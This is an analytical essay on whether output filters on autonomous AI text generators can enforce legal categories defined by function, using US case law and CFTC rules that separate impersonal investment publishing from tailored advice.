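# Can output filters enforce legal categories that are defined by function rather than wording?

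## What is a category defined by function, and what does an output filter check?

An output filter checks text from an AI system before anyone reads it, then passes, blocks or rewrites it. Firms use such filters partly to keep automated writing within the law. Some legal rules are about wording, which a filter can check, but others depend on what a message does, for whom, and what the sender knew about that person. Under US financial law, for example, anyone may publish general comment on investments, but someone in the business of advising other people on them normally has to register with a regulator. The words alone do not always show whether someone is publishing general comment or running an advice business.

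A newsletter might print the sentence "Sell December corn, stop at $4.50" for all its subscribers. It means selling a futures contract (an agreement to deliver corn in December at a price fixed today) and buying it back if the price rises to $4.50 a bushel, to limit the loss. An adviser who has been watching one client's account might send that client the same six words after seeing that the client holds more corn contracts than the margin (the cash deposit behind them) can safely support.

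The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the Commodity Exchange Act that covers corn futures, has ruled on almost exactly this pair. The CFTC's *Exemption From Registration as a Commodity Trading Advisor* (2000) frees sellers of trading advice from registration if they neither trade clients' accounts for them nor give advice "based on, or tailored to" the positions or other circumstances of particular clients. In one of the rule's worked examples, an advisor tells clients only whether to buy or sell a contract and where, if anywhere, to place the stop. The advisor gives every client the same advice daily, by e-mail, fax, website, telephone and face to face, and is exempt. In another example, an advisor who monitors a client's positions and margin and advises on that basis must register. CustomsMobile's repost of the regulation, *Exemption from registration as a commodity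 trading advisor*, confirms that the test had not changed by early 2026.

The CFTC based its distinction between personalized and standardized advice on how people use each. It reasoned that a client whose circumstances the advisor has studied will probably substitute the advisor's judgment for their own and act on it directly, as they would with a doctor or lawyer, while readers of a book or periodical ordinarily treat it as a source of ideas to work into their own thinking. The CFTC also considered free speech, because two federal courts had just held that the First Amendment barred the government from requiring publishers of standardized trading advice to register.

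The Commission considers the medium only in borderline cases. It had proposed a third condition, which would have denied the exemption to anyone advising through personal channels such as telephone calls, but dropped it. In its examples, a seminar speaker who answers questions with trading advice is exempt if they ask the audience nothing about themselves, but not if they first ask each questioner about income, debts and holdings and vary the recommendation accordingly. Sending similar advice to whole groups of clients with similar profiles is not exempt either, because the advice still depends on the profiles. But a website may ask whether a visitor prefers agricultural or financial futures and tailor its advice to the answer, since the visitor is only choosing which service to buy.

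Advice about stocks and bonds falls under a different statute, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which excludes publishers that meet certain conditions. Caspi, Felber and Gillis, in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, summarize these conditions from the Supreme Court's decision in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985): the advice is impersonal, the commentary is disinterested rather than promotional, and the publication has a general and regular circulation. Impersonal advice can name a security to buy, but unlike tailored advice, it is not based on any particular reader's circumstances.

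A legal category is *functional* when its boundary depends on what a communication does, for whom and on what basis, rather than on its wording. Tailored advice is one example.

The same body of commodity rules also contains categories fixed by wording. According to the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, the statement "past performance is not necessarily indicative of future results" must appear in capitals before any presentation of past performance. For simulated results, the rules prescribe a paragraph word for word, and even advisors who are exempt from registration must print it. A program can check for a fixed string perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states this formally for a finite list of phrases, where a very simple machine that reads the text once from beginning to end always gives the right answer.

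Even this rule is not purely about wording. The required paragraph must be "prominently disclosed", and it is required only when a text presents simulated results, so someone has to recognize such results before searching for the string is useful. Most real rules combine wording and function in this way. A label that is easy to check may also fail to settle the functional question. Adding "this is not personal advice" to the adviser's message about corn would not change what the adviser had looked at before writing it. Caspi and colleagues also doubt that such disclaimers would do much to protect users, because the tools are so personalized and persuasive.

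### From input to reader

An AI system's inputs are its standing instructions, market prices, the user's question if there is one, and perhaps a customer's file. The generator, usually a large language model, turns these into text, and the filter checks it. If the text passes, the system releases it by posting it on a page, mailing it to a list or answering one person. Somebody then reads it and may trade on it. Here are the two corn messages on that path, with an AI system in place of the human adviser.

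| Stage | Newsletter | Message to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Corn prices and a trading rule | Corn prices, a trading rule, the client's positions and margin |
| Generated text | "Sell December corn, stop at $4.50" | "Sell December corn, stop at $4.50" |
| What the filter sees, if it sees only the text | That sentence | That sentence |
| Release | To every subscriber | To one account holder |
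| Reader | Weighs it with other ideas | Probably acts on it |

The CFTC's test mostly concerns the first row, and the publisher's exclusion in securities law also concerns the fourth. A *text-only filter* receives the generated text but no information about the reader, the inputs or the distribution, so it cannot check either row.

Some filters can check users' prompts as well as the model's responses. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a set of them called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests, for example, that a banking application could use them to block illegal investment advice in both prompts and responses. In *FinGuard* (2026), a research project on detecting breaches of financial regulation, annotators read the user's question when they judge each response. A user's question can include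 relevant facts, such as "I'm 63 and all my savings are in corn", but a filter can't check the customer's file or the mailing list unless someone has put them into the prompt.

### Three kinds of filter

A *word-list filter* catches any text that contains a word, phrase or pattern on its list. The AWS version blocks exact matches, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. If "you should buy" were on its list, it would block "you should buy wheat" but let through "wheat would be a sensible purchase for you".

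A *classifier* is a model trained on labeled examples, some inside the category and some outside it. It scores each new text, and the system blocks the text if the score is above a threshold the operator sets.

A *language-model judge* takes a written policy and a text, and outputs whether the text breaks the policy. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) prints the full prompt for one such judge. The policy is one long sentence listing forbidden things, ending with "unqualified medical, legal, or financial advice for high-stakes decisions". The user's message and the assistant's response follow, and the judge must return one sentence of reasoning and a score from 0 to 5. "Unqualified" could mean that the advice lacks caveats or that the adviser lacks credentials, but the CFTC asks about neither.

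Written policies tend to go wrong by describing a subject where the law describes a relationship. Bedrock Guardrails also lets a customer block whole topics, and the sample topic in AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* is "Investment Advice". The sample definition covers inquiries, guidance or recommendations about managing or allocating assets for a return. It does not mention who the reader is or what the advice is based on, so it fits both corn messages equally well. A customer could not easily fix this, because the legal category has many exceptions, including the publisher's exclusion, while a definition is limited to 200 characters and AWS tells customers not to write exceptions into one.

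AWS offers the sample for a bank that wants its assistant to avoid the subject entirely, and the setting is sensible for that use. It would block most of what an investment newsletter publishes.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter's mistake is either a *miss*, where it passes a forbidden text, or a *false alarm*, where it blocks a permitted one. As Amer and colleagues point out, a filter can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by passing everything. Keeping both low at once is harder. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more forbidden texts but also blocks more permitted ones.

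The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on who runs the filter. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Lines*, tested language-model judges on investment advice for the asset manager BlackRock. Their main measure was recall, the share of conversations containing advice that the judge catches, because in compliance work a miss is worse than a false alarm. That seems right for a company's customer-service chatbot, which can decline to answer with little loss. It is less obviously right for a publisher, whose product is the commentary itself, because every false alarm removes a lawful article. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall.

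### When nobody else reads the text

For most of the history of these rules, a person such as a newsletter editor or a brokerage compliance officer checked the draft before it reached readers. An *autonomous generator* is an AI system that writes and releases text without human review of each item. People may test the system beforehand and review its logs afterwards, but the filter is often the only check on an individual item before release.

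The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, lists agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" first among the risks of AI agents in *GenAI*, and it suggests that firms have humans review model outputs. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The most common use FINRA had found a year before was summarizing documents and extracting information from them, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of brokers let models write to customers unsupervised.

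Human reviewers also know things that are not in the text. A compliance officer who sees the message about corn can ask who it is for and open the client's file. Brokerage rules assume someone can do this. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication "depending on audience and distribution". Each class requires its own review, so the class is a functional category that somebody has to settle before the right review can begin. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* notes that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A text-only filter that replaces the reviewer can at best supply a second opinion on the prose, without the reviewer's access to facts about the reader.

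### Two questions to keep apart

Whether a filter can hold an autonomous generator on one side of a functional line is really two questions, and they have different answers.

One question is whether a filter can recognize the category when the evidence is in the text it checks. "With forty contracts and that little margin, you ought to sell" is openly tailored to the user. A word list may well miss it, a good judge probably will catch it, and better models should do better still. Cases are harder when the evidence is spread across several replies. Li and colleagues built conversations about bonds in which no single reply amounts to advice but the whole may add up to a strategy for that user. They argue that keywords are not enough there, and a filter that looks at one reply at a time has little evidence to use.

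Amer and colleagues prove a mathematical limit on output filters. If a generator can produce every possible text, a filter with no misses and no false alarms exists only where some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. No such algorithm exists for some policies that depend on whether a text is true, or on what it does when run as a program. They do not show that investment advice is such a case. Their result also sets no minimum on a filter's average error, so an imperfect filter could still be very good, and it does not apply to systems with a maximum output length, such as deployed chatbots.

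The other question is whether the text holds enough information for anyone to recognize the category. The theorem does not address this, because it treats a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. No such set can classify "Sell December corn, stop at $4.50" correctly, because it is impersonal advice in the newsletter and tailored advice in the client's inbox. A text-only filter that gives it one verdict must be wrong about one of them. A more capable filter would not help, since even a commodities lawyer shown only those six words could not say whether the sender had to register without knowing who received them and what the sender had looked at beforehand.

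## When does publishing about investments become advising?

Under the Investment Advisers Act, a person who makes money by writing about stocks is an adviser unless an exclusion applies. The Act's definition covers anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on what securities are worth or whether to buy or sell them, "either directly or through publications or writings". It also covers anyone whose regular paid business includes issuing "analyses or reports concerning securities". The Act sets no numerical threshold for how much advising counts as a business. Someone who sells a newsletter that recommends stocks fits both parts of the definition.

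An adviser has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), keep certain records and follow special rules on contracts and fraud. The SEC can revoke the registration of an adviser who commits certain crimes, and anyone who keeps advising without registration risks an injunction or prosecution.

The law excludes publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine "or business or financial publication" that is "of general and regular circulation". Congress did not define these terms. Their current meaning comes mostly from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), which involved an unusually unsympathetic publisher.

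### A barred adviser's newsletters

Christopher Lowe ran an investment firm that was registered with the SEC from 1974 to 1981. During those years he was convicted of misappropriating a client's money, advising in New York without filing the required application, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud on a client, and stealing from a bank. In May 1981 the SEC revoked the firm's registration and ordered Lowe not to associate with any investment adviser. The SEC found that his conduct "could hardly be more serious", and the appeals court quoted that finding in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. L Lowe* (1984).

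Lowe kept publishing. The main newsletter, the *Lowe Investment and Financial Letter*, mixed general commentary on the securities and bullion markets with specific recommendations to buy, sell or hold. It had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, who could also call a hotline for current information. Lowe advertised it as twice-monthly but published only eight issues in the fifteen months after the SEC's order. A second letter, on lower-priced stocks, had 278 paying subscribers, and a chart service with about 40 subscribers never published an issue.

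A little over a year after its order, the SEC sued to stop the publications, arguing that Lowe was advising for money without being registered. Subscribers who testified complained that issues came irregularly, but the SEC did not contend that anything in the newsletters was false or materially misleading, and nobody showed that Lowe had traded in the recommended securities.

### A rule about content and a rule about channels

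The trial court mostly refused the SEC's request. Weinstein's *Memorandum and Order* (1983) allowed Lowe to keep publishing but barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person.

The appeals court reversed. It found that the Act does not distinguish between advice to one person and impersonal advice in print, and it compared Lowe to a disbarred lawyer who wants to go on selling legal advice. But it said Lowe could still publish views on matters such as interest rates, elections or the likelihood of war, and it forbade only the sale of advice about specific securities. The Supreme Court understood this to mean that the newsletters could apparently continue without that advice. The appeals court left open whether Lowe could recommend whole groups of securities, such as airlines or brewers.

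One court had regulated the channel and the other the content. Applied to Lowe, the rules sort the same messages differently.

| Message from Lowe | Appeals court's content rule | Trial court's channel rule |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter on interest rates | Allowed | Allowed |
| Newsletter recommending airline stocks as a group | Left open | Allowed |
| Newsletter recommending one company's shares | Barred | Allowed |
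| Letter to one subscriber on interest rates | Apparently allowed | Barred |
| Letter to one subscriber recommending one company's shares | Barred | Barred |

An output filter could enforce the content rule fairly well, using a list of companies and their ticker symbols and a classifier to tell recommendations from news. It would make mistakes, but the evidence it needs is in the text. Lowe had to disconnect the telephone to comply with the channel rule, which depends on how advice is delivered. A filter that sees only the text cannot enforce that rule, because a newsletter and a private letter can contain the same paragraph.

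The Supreme Court overturned the appeals court's judgment and with it the content rule, the one restriction that a text-only filter could have enforced. Lowe did not contest the trial court's ban on a hotline for personal advice.

A cautious publisher could still adopt the content rule voluntarily, but it would give up the recommendations that many readers pay for and still wouldn't be entirely safe. A letter telling one retired subscriber to move half their savings from shares into bonds names no security, yet it is plainly about that subscriber. The channel rule is also crude, since a private letter may contain only general commentary.

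### What the Supreme Court meant by personal

All eight justices who took part in *Lowe* agreed that the newsletters could continue. Five of them, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, held that Lowe was not an investment adviser.

Stevens relied heavily on what Congress heard in 1940. Investment counsellors had testified that they worked through close and confidential contact with each client, and one called the business "tailor-made". The SEC's own counsel gave the Senate a report from Illinois warning that licensing publishers of investment advice might violate the freedom of the press. While considering the bill, Congress expanded the exclusion from newspapers and newsmagazines to include business and financial publications. The majority concluded that Congress wanted to regulate personalized advice, along with any publishing that normally accompanies it, and to leave the rest of the press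 alone.

On this reading, "bona fide" means genuine. A genuine publication offers disinterested commentary, unlike the promotional material of a "tout", who talks up a stock for gain. The phrase describes the publication, not its publisher, so Lowe's criminal record was irrelevant.

The phrase "general and regular circulation" does not cover people who send bulletins "from time to time" about buying and selling stocks. The Court found Lowe's newsletters regular "in the sense important to the securities market", even though only eight issues had appeared in fifteen months, because nothing suggested that he had timed them to market events.

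The Court then held that advice about specific securities does not by itself give a publication "the personalized character that identifies a professional investment adviser". Advice has that character only if it is "attuned to any specific portfolio or to any client's particular needs". A word-list filter that looks for company names next to "buy" would therefore check whether the text mentions specific securities, when it should check whether the advice is personalized.

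Footnote 57 of the opinion lists three facts that the SEC had failed to establish:

- that Lowe had authority over subscribers' money;
- that subscribers had delegated decisions about their portfolios or accounts to Lowe;
- that there had been "individualized, investment-related interactions" between Lowe and subscribers.

None of these would show up in a copy of the newsletter. The first two depend on contracts and account access. The third might show up in a transcript, if somebody kept one, but it is awkward for an AI system that answers questions, because a private exchange about a user's investments looks like an individualized interaction whatever the answer contains.

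*Lowe* does not settle whether untailored text can count as advising because of the writer's relationship with the recipients. The SEC had argued that investment advising often consists of regularly sending several clients the same newsletter about recent developments, without adapting it to any of them. In footnote 59, the Court replied that nobody had accused Lowe of doing this, and it declined to address the point.

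However, the majority also said that the exclusion does not protect publications that advisers distribute as a normal part of serving their clients. The same newsletter, word for word, could therefore fall outside the Act when a publisher sells it on the open market but inside it when an adviser mails it to clients. The majority held that publications like Lowe's are "at least presumptively" excluded, as long as communications with subscribers stay "entirely impersonal".

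### White's simpler test

Justice White, writing for three justices, agreed with the Supreme Court's result but thought it had misread the Act. He argued that the definition expressly covers people who advise "through publications or writings", and that those words would have little effect if every impersonal publication were excluded. He also pointed to the Act's first year, when about 750 persons and firms registered and 165 of them reported that they sold only uniform publications. The majority answered that a firm may register because it sees an advantage in doing so, even if the Act doesn't require it.

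White preferred the SEC's own test, under which a publication gets the exclusion only if it is "not primarily a vehicle for distributing investment advice". White argued that this test would be much simpler to apply, which seems right. A classifier could also approximate it, since a few issues are usually enough to tell whether a periodical is mostly stock tips.

The majority's test requires evidence that is harder to get, because checking whether commentary is disinterested means comparing the publisher's recommendations with the publisher's own holdings. White objected that the Act gave the SEC no power to make a person disclose those holdings unless it already knew that person was an adviser. He was concerned about *scalping*, in which a publisher buys a stock, publishes a recommendation that may read exactly like an honest one, and sells when readers' buying pushes up the price.

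White would have decided for Lowe on constitutional grounds, and he drew a sharper line than the majority. Under his test, people are practising a profession, which the government may license, when they take "the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercise judgment in light of that client's needs. If a speaker is not exercising judgment for any particular individual "with whose circumstances he is directly acquainted", a licensing rule becomes a restriction on speech.

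White would therefore have kept the fraud and reporting rules in force for newsletters, whereas the majority excluded them from the Act altogether. But both opinions distinguish personal from impersonal advice by looking at what passes between the writer and the reader.

### Why a copy of the paper was not enough

Fifteen years before *Lowe*, another court said explicitly that a publication's text might not be enough to determine its legal status. *The Wall Street Transcript* was a weekly tabloid that mostly reprinted brokers' reports on particular companies. In 1967 the SEC began investigating whether its publisher was an unregistered adviser, and Richard Holman, who ran the paper, refused to hand over documents. A trial judge sided with Holman, partly because the *Transcript* looked so much like a newspaper.

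In *SEC v. Wall Street Transcript* (1970), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for the SEC, holding that the exclusion for publishers depends on a publication's practices and not on the formal "indicia of a newspaper". Newsprint, reporters and wire services prove little, since a dishonest adviser could easily adopt a newspaper format. The court wanted to know whether brokers paid to have their reports printed and whether the editor placed articles by news judgment alone. It wrote that the answer "cannot be ascertained from a copy of the publication itself".

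In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Wall Street Transcript Corp* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that the *Transcript* fell within the exclusion. The court relied on undisputed evidence that the *Transcript* had never taken money for running a report and had never traded in a security it mentioned. The *Transcript* also reprinted reports with full attribution, and only after the brokers had released them publicly.

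The publisher in the 1978 case also argued that it had printed a long disclaimer saying it did not endorse the reports and that its staff had not written them. The court held that neither fact took it outside the basic definition of an adviser. A company whose AI system summarizes other people's research would presumably also fall within that definition and need the exclusion, as the *Transcript* did.

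In *Lowe*, the Supreme Court criticized the Second Circuit's 1970 definition of a bona fide newspaper as one that does not stray so far from normal newspaper activities that the wrongdoing targeted by the Act becomes likely. The Court said this definition reworded the statute, missed the main point of its history and ignored Congress's evident wish to avoid constitutional problems. It also objected to the SEC's focus on content. The Second Circuit had thought the *Transcript*'s emphasis on particular companies was suspicious enough to investigate, but after *Lowe* a paper full of stock recommendations is not suspect for that reason alone.

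That criticism is about which facts matter. It doesn't refute the point that many of them are missing from the printed page. *Lowe* rather supports that point, because the Court relied on the trial record to find that there was no self-interested trading, no control over subscribers' money and no individual exchanges with subscribers.

### Chat rooms and automatic trades

Later cases included some of the facts that the SEC could not show against Lowe. *U.S. S.E.C. v. Park* (2000), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, concerned a stock picker known online as Tokyo Joe. Park attracted 3,800 paying members, who received daily picks by e-mail and could discuss them with Park in a members' chat room. The SEC alleged that the site took in more than $1.1 million in fees, and it accused Park of scalping, posting false performance results, and accepting stock or other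 payment to promote a company.

Park asked the court to dismiss the adviser charges, arguing that the advice was never personalized. The court refused. According to the SEC's account of the later settlement, the judge found that the complaint sufficiently alleged that Park was an investment adviser. Because Park settled, the allegations never went to trial.

The *Park* ruling doesn't single out the chat room as the reason for the result, although the chat room is the closest thing in these cases to a chatbot. In a passage reproduced in *Lingley v. Seeking Alpha, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024), the *Park* judge stressed the allegation that Park sent out advice sporadically each day to exploit certain prices. Official comments on a securities act, on the Maine Legislature's website, cite *Park* for the narrower point that an internet publication, like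 any other, must be bona fide and of general and regular circulation.

In June 2006 the SEC ordered Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher, to stop operating as an unregistered adviser, according to *In the Matter of Weiss Research* (2006), a memo by the law firm Cahill. The order concerned trading instructions that Weiss sent to subscribers of its premium services whenever it saw an opportunity. Weiss also used questionnaires to help people choose a service. If subscribers asked, it sent the instructions straight to their brokers, who executed them automatically.

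The SEC found that Weiss "effectively had investment discretion" for these auto-trading subscribers, which comes close to the control over portfolios that was missing in *Lowe*. The SEC also based its order on personalized communications, but auto-trading shows how a publisher's legal status can change while its words stay the same. An instruction to buy a hundred shares may be identical in a subscriber's inbox and in a broker's order system. A subscriber who gets it by e-mail can ignore it, but an auto-trading subscriber owns the shares before reading anything.

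### Software that flashed "buy" and "sell"

In 2000, two appeals courts decided cases about computer programs that issued trading signals. Both cases concerned futures, so they arose under the Commodity Exchange Act rather than the statute in *Lowe*. That Act's exclusion for publishers is narrower and applies only if giving advice is "solely incidental" to the publisher's business.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a trading system called Recurrence. AVCO, the company that sold it, offered five versions, the first two as books and the rest as software, for $1,500 to $4,500. Users fed the software live prices for Swiss franc or Japanese yen futures, and it signaled when to buy or sell, where to put a stop and where to take profits. In its advertisements, AVCO told users to follow the signals "with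 no second-guessing" and called for a "lack of ego". One advertisement claimed a gain from $10,000 to $544,704 without disclosing that the trades were simulated. People who actually traded on the signals lost substantial sums.

The CFTC sued for fraud and for failure to register. AVCO's owner, Anthony Vartuli, unsuccessfully invoked *Lowe*. Selling Recurrence was AVCO's main business, so the advice was not incidental to another activity. The trial court had said the advice was personalized, but the appellate judges doubted this because the sellers had learned nothing about individual users' needs, resources or sophistication. Under this statute, however, a seller of impersonal advice could still be a commodity trading advisor.

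A duty to register before publishing is a prior restraint on speech, so there was still a constitutional question. The Second Circuit held that Recurrence, as AVCO sold it, was not the kind of speech the First Amendment protects, because its signals were supposed to produce trades "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The court saw no relevant difference between a customer placing trades this way and the signals triggering them electronically.

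The same program might be protected speech if AVCO sold it differently. The court noted that some buyers had doubtless used Recurrence only as a source of information, and that for them its output may well have been protected. The trial court's injunction would have required registration even if AVCO offered the program as academic commentary on the markets. The appeals court told the trial court to limit the injunction to systems for automatic trading, and left open whether the government could ever require registration for a program offered as commentary.

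The word "sell" on a user's screen could be protected or unprotected, depending on how AVCO marketed the program and how buyers used it. The advertisements provided the key evidence.

*Vartuli* does not make every blunt instruction unprotected, let alone turn it into personal advice. The court warned that orders and instructions are extremely common, such as those doctors give patients and diners give waiters, and said that any claim that such language lacks full protection needs careful, particular analysis. A newsletter's "Sell December corn" is also an instruction, but its readers normally decide for themselves whether to follow it.

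About six months earlier, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit had considered a very similar product in *R&W Technical Services Ltd. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000). R&W had sold more than 1,000 copies of its program at about $2,500 each. The judges called the sellers "impersonal publishers" because the recommendations did not draw on any knowledge of a user's finances. They wrote that selling the program was in substance the same as running it at home and faxing subscribers a daily report.

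R&W lost anyway, mainly because advising was its business. The Fifth Circuit added a second reason, which the Second Circuit later adopted in *Vartuli*. R&W's software was programmed to issue recommendations only when the market met certain conditions, whereas the Supreme Court had called Lowe's newsletters regular because their timing did not follow market activity. R&W's signals could therefore be impersonal and still fail the requirement of regular dissemination.

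### Alerts matched to a portfolio

Seeking Alpha, a website with more than 200,000 paying subscribers, publishes articles by independent authors and grades thousands of stocks using labels such as "Strong Buy" and "Hold". Subscribers can link their brokerage accounts to the site, which then alerts them when ratings change for stocks they own and warns them if a holding is "at high risk of performing badly".

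Two subscribers sued in 2023 to get their fees back, arguing that all this made Seeking Alpha an unregistered investment adviser. They called the service customized and individualized, and in an everyday sense it is. The court in *Lingley* dismissed the complaint, holding that the portfolio features "merely allow the subscriber to filter generally available content". Anyone else could find the same ratings or sign up for the same alerts. The subscribers had not alleged that any article, rating or warning was "created specifically for Plaintiffs and delivered only to them".

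The court's "filter" does the opposite of an output filter. It uses facts about a reader to pick out published items that the reader may want. The decision therefore allows a publisher to use a reader's holdings, at least to choose among items it has already published to everyone.

The ruling has limited authority because it comes from a single trial court, which ruled on the complaint alone and gave the subscribers thirty days to file a new one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the subscribers had to plead facts showing that the exclusion did not apply. Katten, another law firm, still advises operators of auto-trading platforms, index providers and sellers of model portfolios to be careful about how they set up their services.

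The subscribers also argued that Seeking Alpha's circulation was not regular, because its ratings and alerts change whenever the market does. *Lowe*'s language about timing supported them, but the Southern District of New York said they were reading it "hyperliterally". It held that publications are regular in the ordinary sense if readers can count on them to be updated when news breaks, and that a stricter rule would exclude virtually every modern financial news organization. It read the Supreme Court's remarks on timing as referring to touts and tipsters who defraud the public.

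This is hard to square with *R&W*. By the Fifth Circuit's own account, R&W's software analyzed prices each day and made recommendations for the next morning's opening, which sounds about as regular as Seeking Alpha's daily portfolio summary. That weakens the argument that the cases differ because Seeking Alpha publishes all the time, while R&W's software issued recommendations only when market conditions triggered them. The statutes differ, and the exclusion in the Investment Advisers Act is broader. But the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from the *Lingley* court, had approved the stricter reading in *Vartuli* and described the two statutes' wording on this point as identical.

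*Lingley* seems to have the stronger argument. Punishing a publisher for reacting to news would be a strange way to protect investors, provided the publisher isn't trading on the reaction. But the point is unsettled, and it matters for an autonomous generator that writes only when a price crosses some threshold. Its operator could reduce the risk by also publishing on a fixed schedule, which is easy to verify from a log of release times but not from the articles.

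### When the text is written for one reader

*Lingley* depends on the ratings and warnings having existed before any particular person subscribed. A language model can write something new for each person who asks. None of these courts had to rule on whether that counts as advising, and the answer probably depends on what the model adds.

Suppose a website lowers its rating of a company from "Hold" to "Sell", and a model sends a shareholder the message, "The company you asked us to watch has just been downgraded to Sell." The message is new and goes to only one person, but the only judgment in it is one the site has published to everybody. Seeking Alpha's warnings about subscribers' own stocks were much like this, and the reasoning in *Lingley* should cover it.

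Suppose instead that the model has access to the reader's account and writes, "This is now a third of your savings, so sell half before you retire in March." That advice wasn't on the site for other subscribers to find, and it wouldn't have suited them. It is attuned to a specific portfolio, in *Lowe*'s words, White's description of a professional also fits it, and *Lingley* doesn't protect it.

The difficult case is a reader who asks, "Is this company overpriced?" and discloses nothing else. *R&W* offers some support for calling the answer impersonal. Like a model, the software in that case produced fresh output for one user at a time, on that user's own computer. The court treated this as no different from faxing everyone a report, because the program had no information about the user's finances. A model that answers only from public information is in a similar position, and it would give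 roughly the same answer to anyone who asked the same question.

However, the answer is created for one person and delivered only to them, which is close to how *Lingley* described what Seeking Alpha had not done. It may also be an individualized, investment-related interaction of the kind mentioned in footnote 57. Even if the advice is impersonal, the exclusion protects *publications* of general circulation, and a private reply that nobody else can look up does not obviously circulate. A publisher could solve part of this problem by posting the questions and answers where all subscribers can see them, as a newspaper does with an advice column.

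A publisher could also stretch *Lingley* to protect almost anything. Ten yes-or-no facts about a reader, such as whether they are retired or in debt, give 1,024 possible profiles. The publisher could have a model write an investment article for each profile, put them all on its website, and send each subscriber the one that fits their details. Each article would resemble an ordinary magazine piece about investing in retirement or while paying off debts, and the matching would resemble Seeking Alpha's alerts. But the subscriber would get much the same advice as from an adviser who had asked about those ten facts.

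Taken literally, *Lingley* would allow a publisher to write a separate article for each investor profile, since every article is generally available. But the CFTC treats such profile-based advice from commodity advisors as tailored. *Lowe* probably supports the same conclusion, because its test is whether advice is attuned to a client's needs, and an article can be attuned to them even if anyone can read it. Before language models, hardly anyone could write so many versions, so courts had little reason to decide whether the test should be who else could have read the advice or whose circumstances determined it.

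## Can the text alone show whether advice is tailored?

The CFTC treats advice about futures as tailored if particular clients' circumstances determined it, however many people can read it. This test comes from Rule 4.14(a)(9), which the CFTC adopted in March 2000. The rule exempts commodity trading advisors from registration if they neither direct client accounts nor give advice "based on, or tailored to" particular clients' circumstances. Directing an account means having authority to trade for the client without asking them about each trade.

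Advisors do not apply for this exemption, so they judge their own status, and no official would check an autonomous generator's messages before they went out. Only a related exemption, for certain securities advisers, requires a notice, according to a 2007 CFTC document in the Federal Register. The changes the CFTC proposed in August 2026 also concern other exemptions; the law firm Lowenstein Sandler summarizes them in *CFTC Proposes Restoring the CPO and CTA Registration Exemptions*.

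### The lawsuits behind the rule

The CFTC wrote the rule after losing twice in court. In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), four publishers of futures newsletters, books, trading manuals and software, joined by five of their readers, challenged the registration requirement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Advising without registration was a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. The publishers admitted that they were commodity trading advisors, since trading advice was their main business, but argued that the First Amendment protected them.

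After a three-day trial, the judge made 155 numbered findings of fact. Many describe how the publishers worked and what they knew about their readers. None of the publishers controlled customers' accounts. Each sent identical copies to every buyer and knew nothing about any individual reader's needs. The software did not take a user's capital, goals or holdings as input, and anyone who entered the same prices and settings got the same output. Some of the publications recommended specific trades, but the court still held that the publishers were not exercising judgment on behalf of their customers, and that requiring them to register was an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

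Two of the publishers had come fairly close to asking readers about themselves. The order form on Robert Miner's website asked which markets and time frames interested a customer. Miner used the answers to tell people about publications they might like, but the publications he sent them were the same ones everyone else received.

Frank Taucher made buyers of one product sign a contract stating that they could accept its losses given their "family, business, emotional, financial, mental, physical situation and age". He never received or assessed that information and left buyers to check it for themselves. A classifier could easily mistake the contract for a sign of tailored advice because it reads like an adviser's questionnaire. The classifier would find no such sign in "Sell December corn", though that might come from an adviser who knows all those things about the client.

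In the other case, a federal trial court in Illinois also held that Commodity Trend Service, which sold advice through publications, faxes and telephone messages, did not have to register. According to a letter to the Senate from the U.S. Department of Justice (2000), the court treated even specific buy and sell recommendations as impersonal, as long as the publisher neither tailored them to any subscriber's finances nor communicated personally with subscribers.

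The government then dropped its registration appeals because the new rule exempted both sets of publishers. Neither appeals court ruled on whether the registration requirement was constitutional. In *Commodity Trend Service, Inc. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000), the Seventh Circuit held that the fraud rules still covered the company but that it owed its customers no fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act loyally in a client's interest. The company had pointed out that two of its customers might be on opposite sides of the same trade, so it could not be loyal to both.

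The *Taucher* publishers also sought their legal fees, which they could recover only if the government's defence had been unreasonable. A magistrate judge awarded them $182,425.55, calling the difference between a professional's advice to a client and a writer's advice to any reader "self-evident and obvious". The D.C. Circuit reversed the award in *Taucher v. Brown-Hruska* (2005). Judge John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, noted that the opinions the trial court had relied on called the distinction "rough". If lawyers could reasonably disagree about the distinction after a full trial, a filter that sees only one message is poorly placed to draw it.

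### The test that the CFTC dropped

The CFTC's first draft of the rule, published in December 1999, would have been much easier to automate. It had an extra condition that ruled out advice through any "personally interactive communications with individual clients", and an operator could have checked most of that from the design of its product, without reading any messages.

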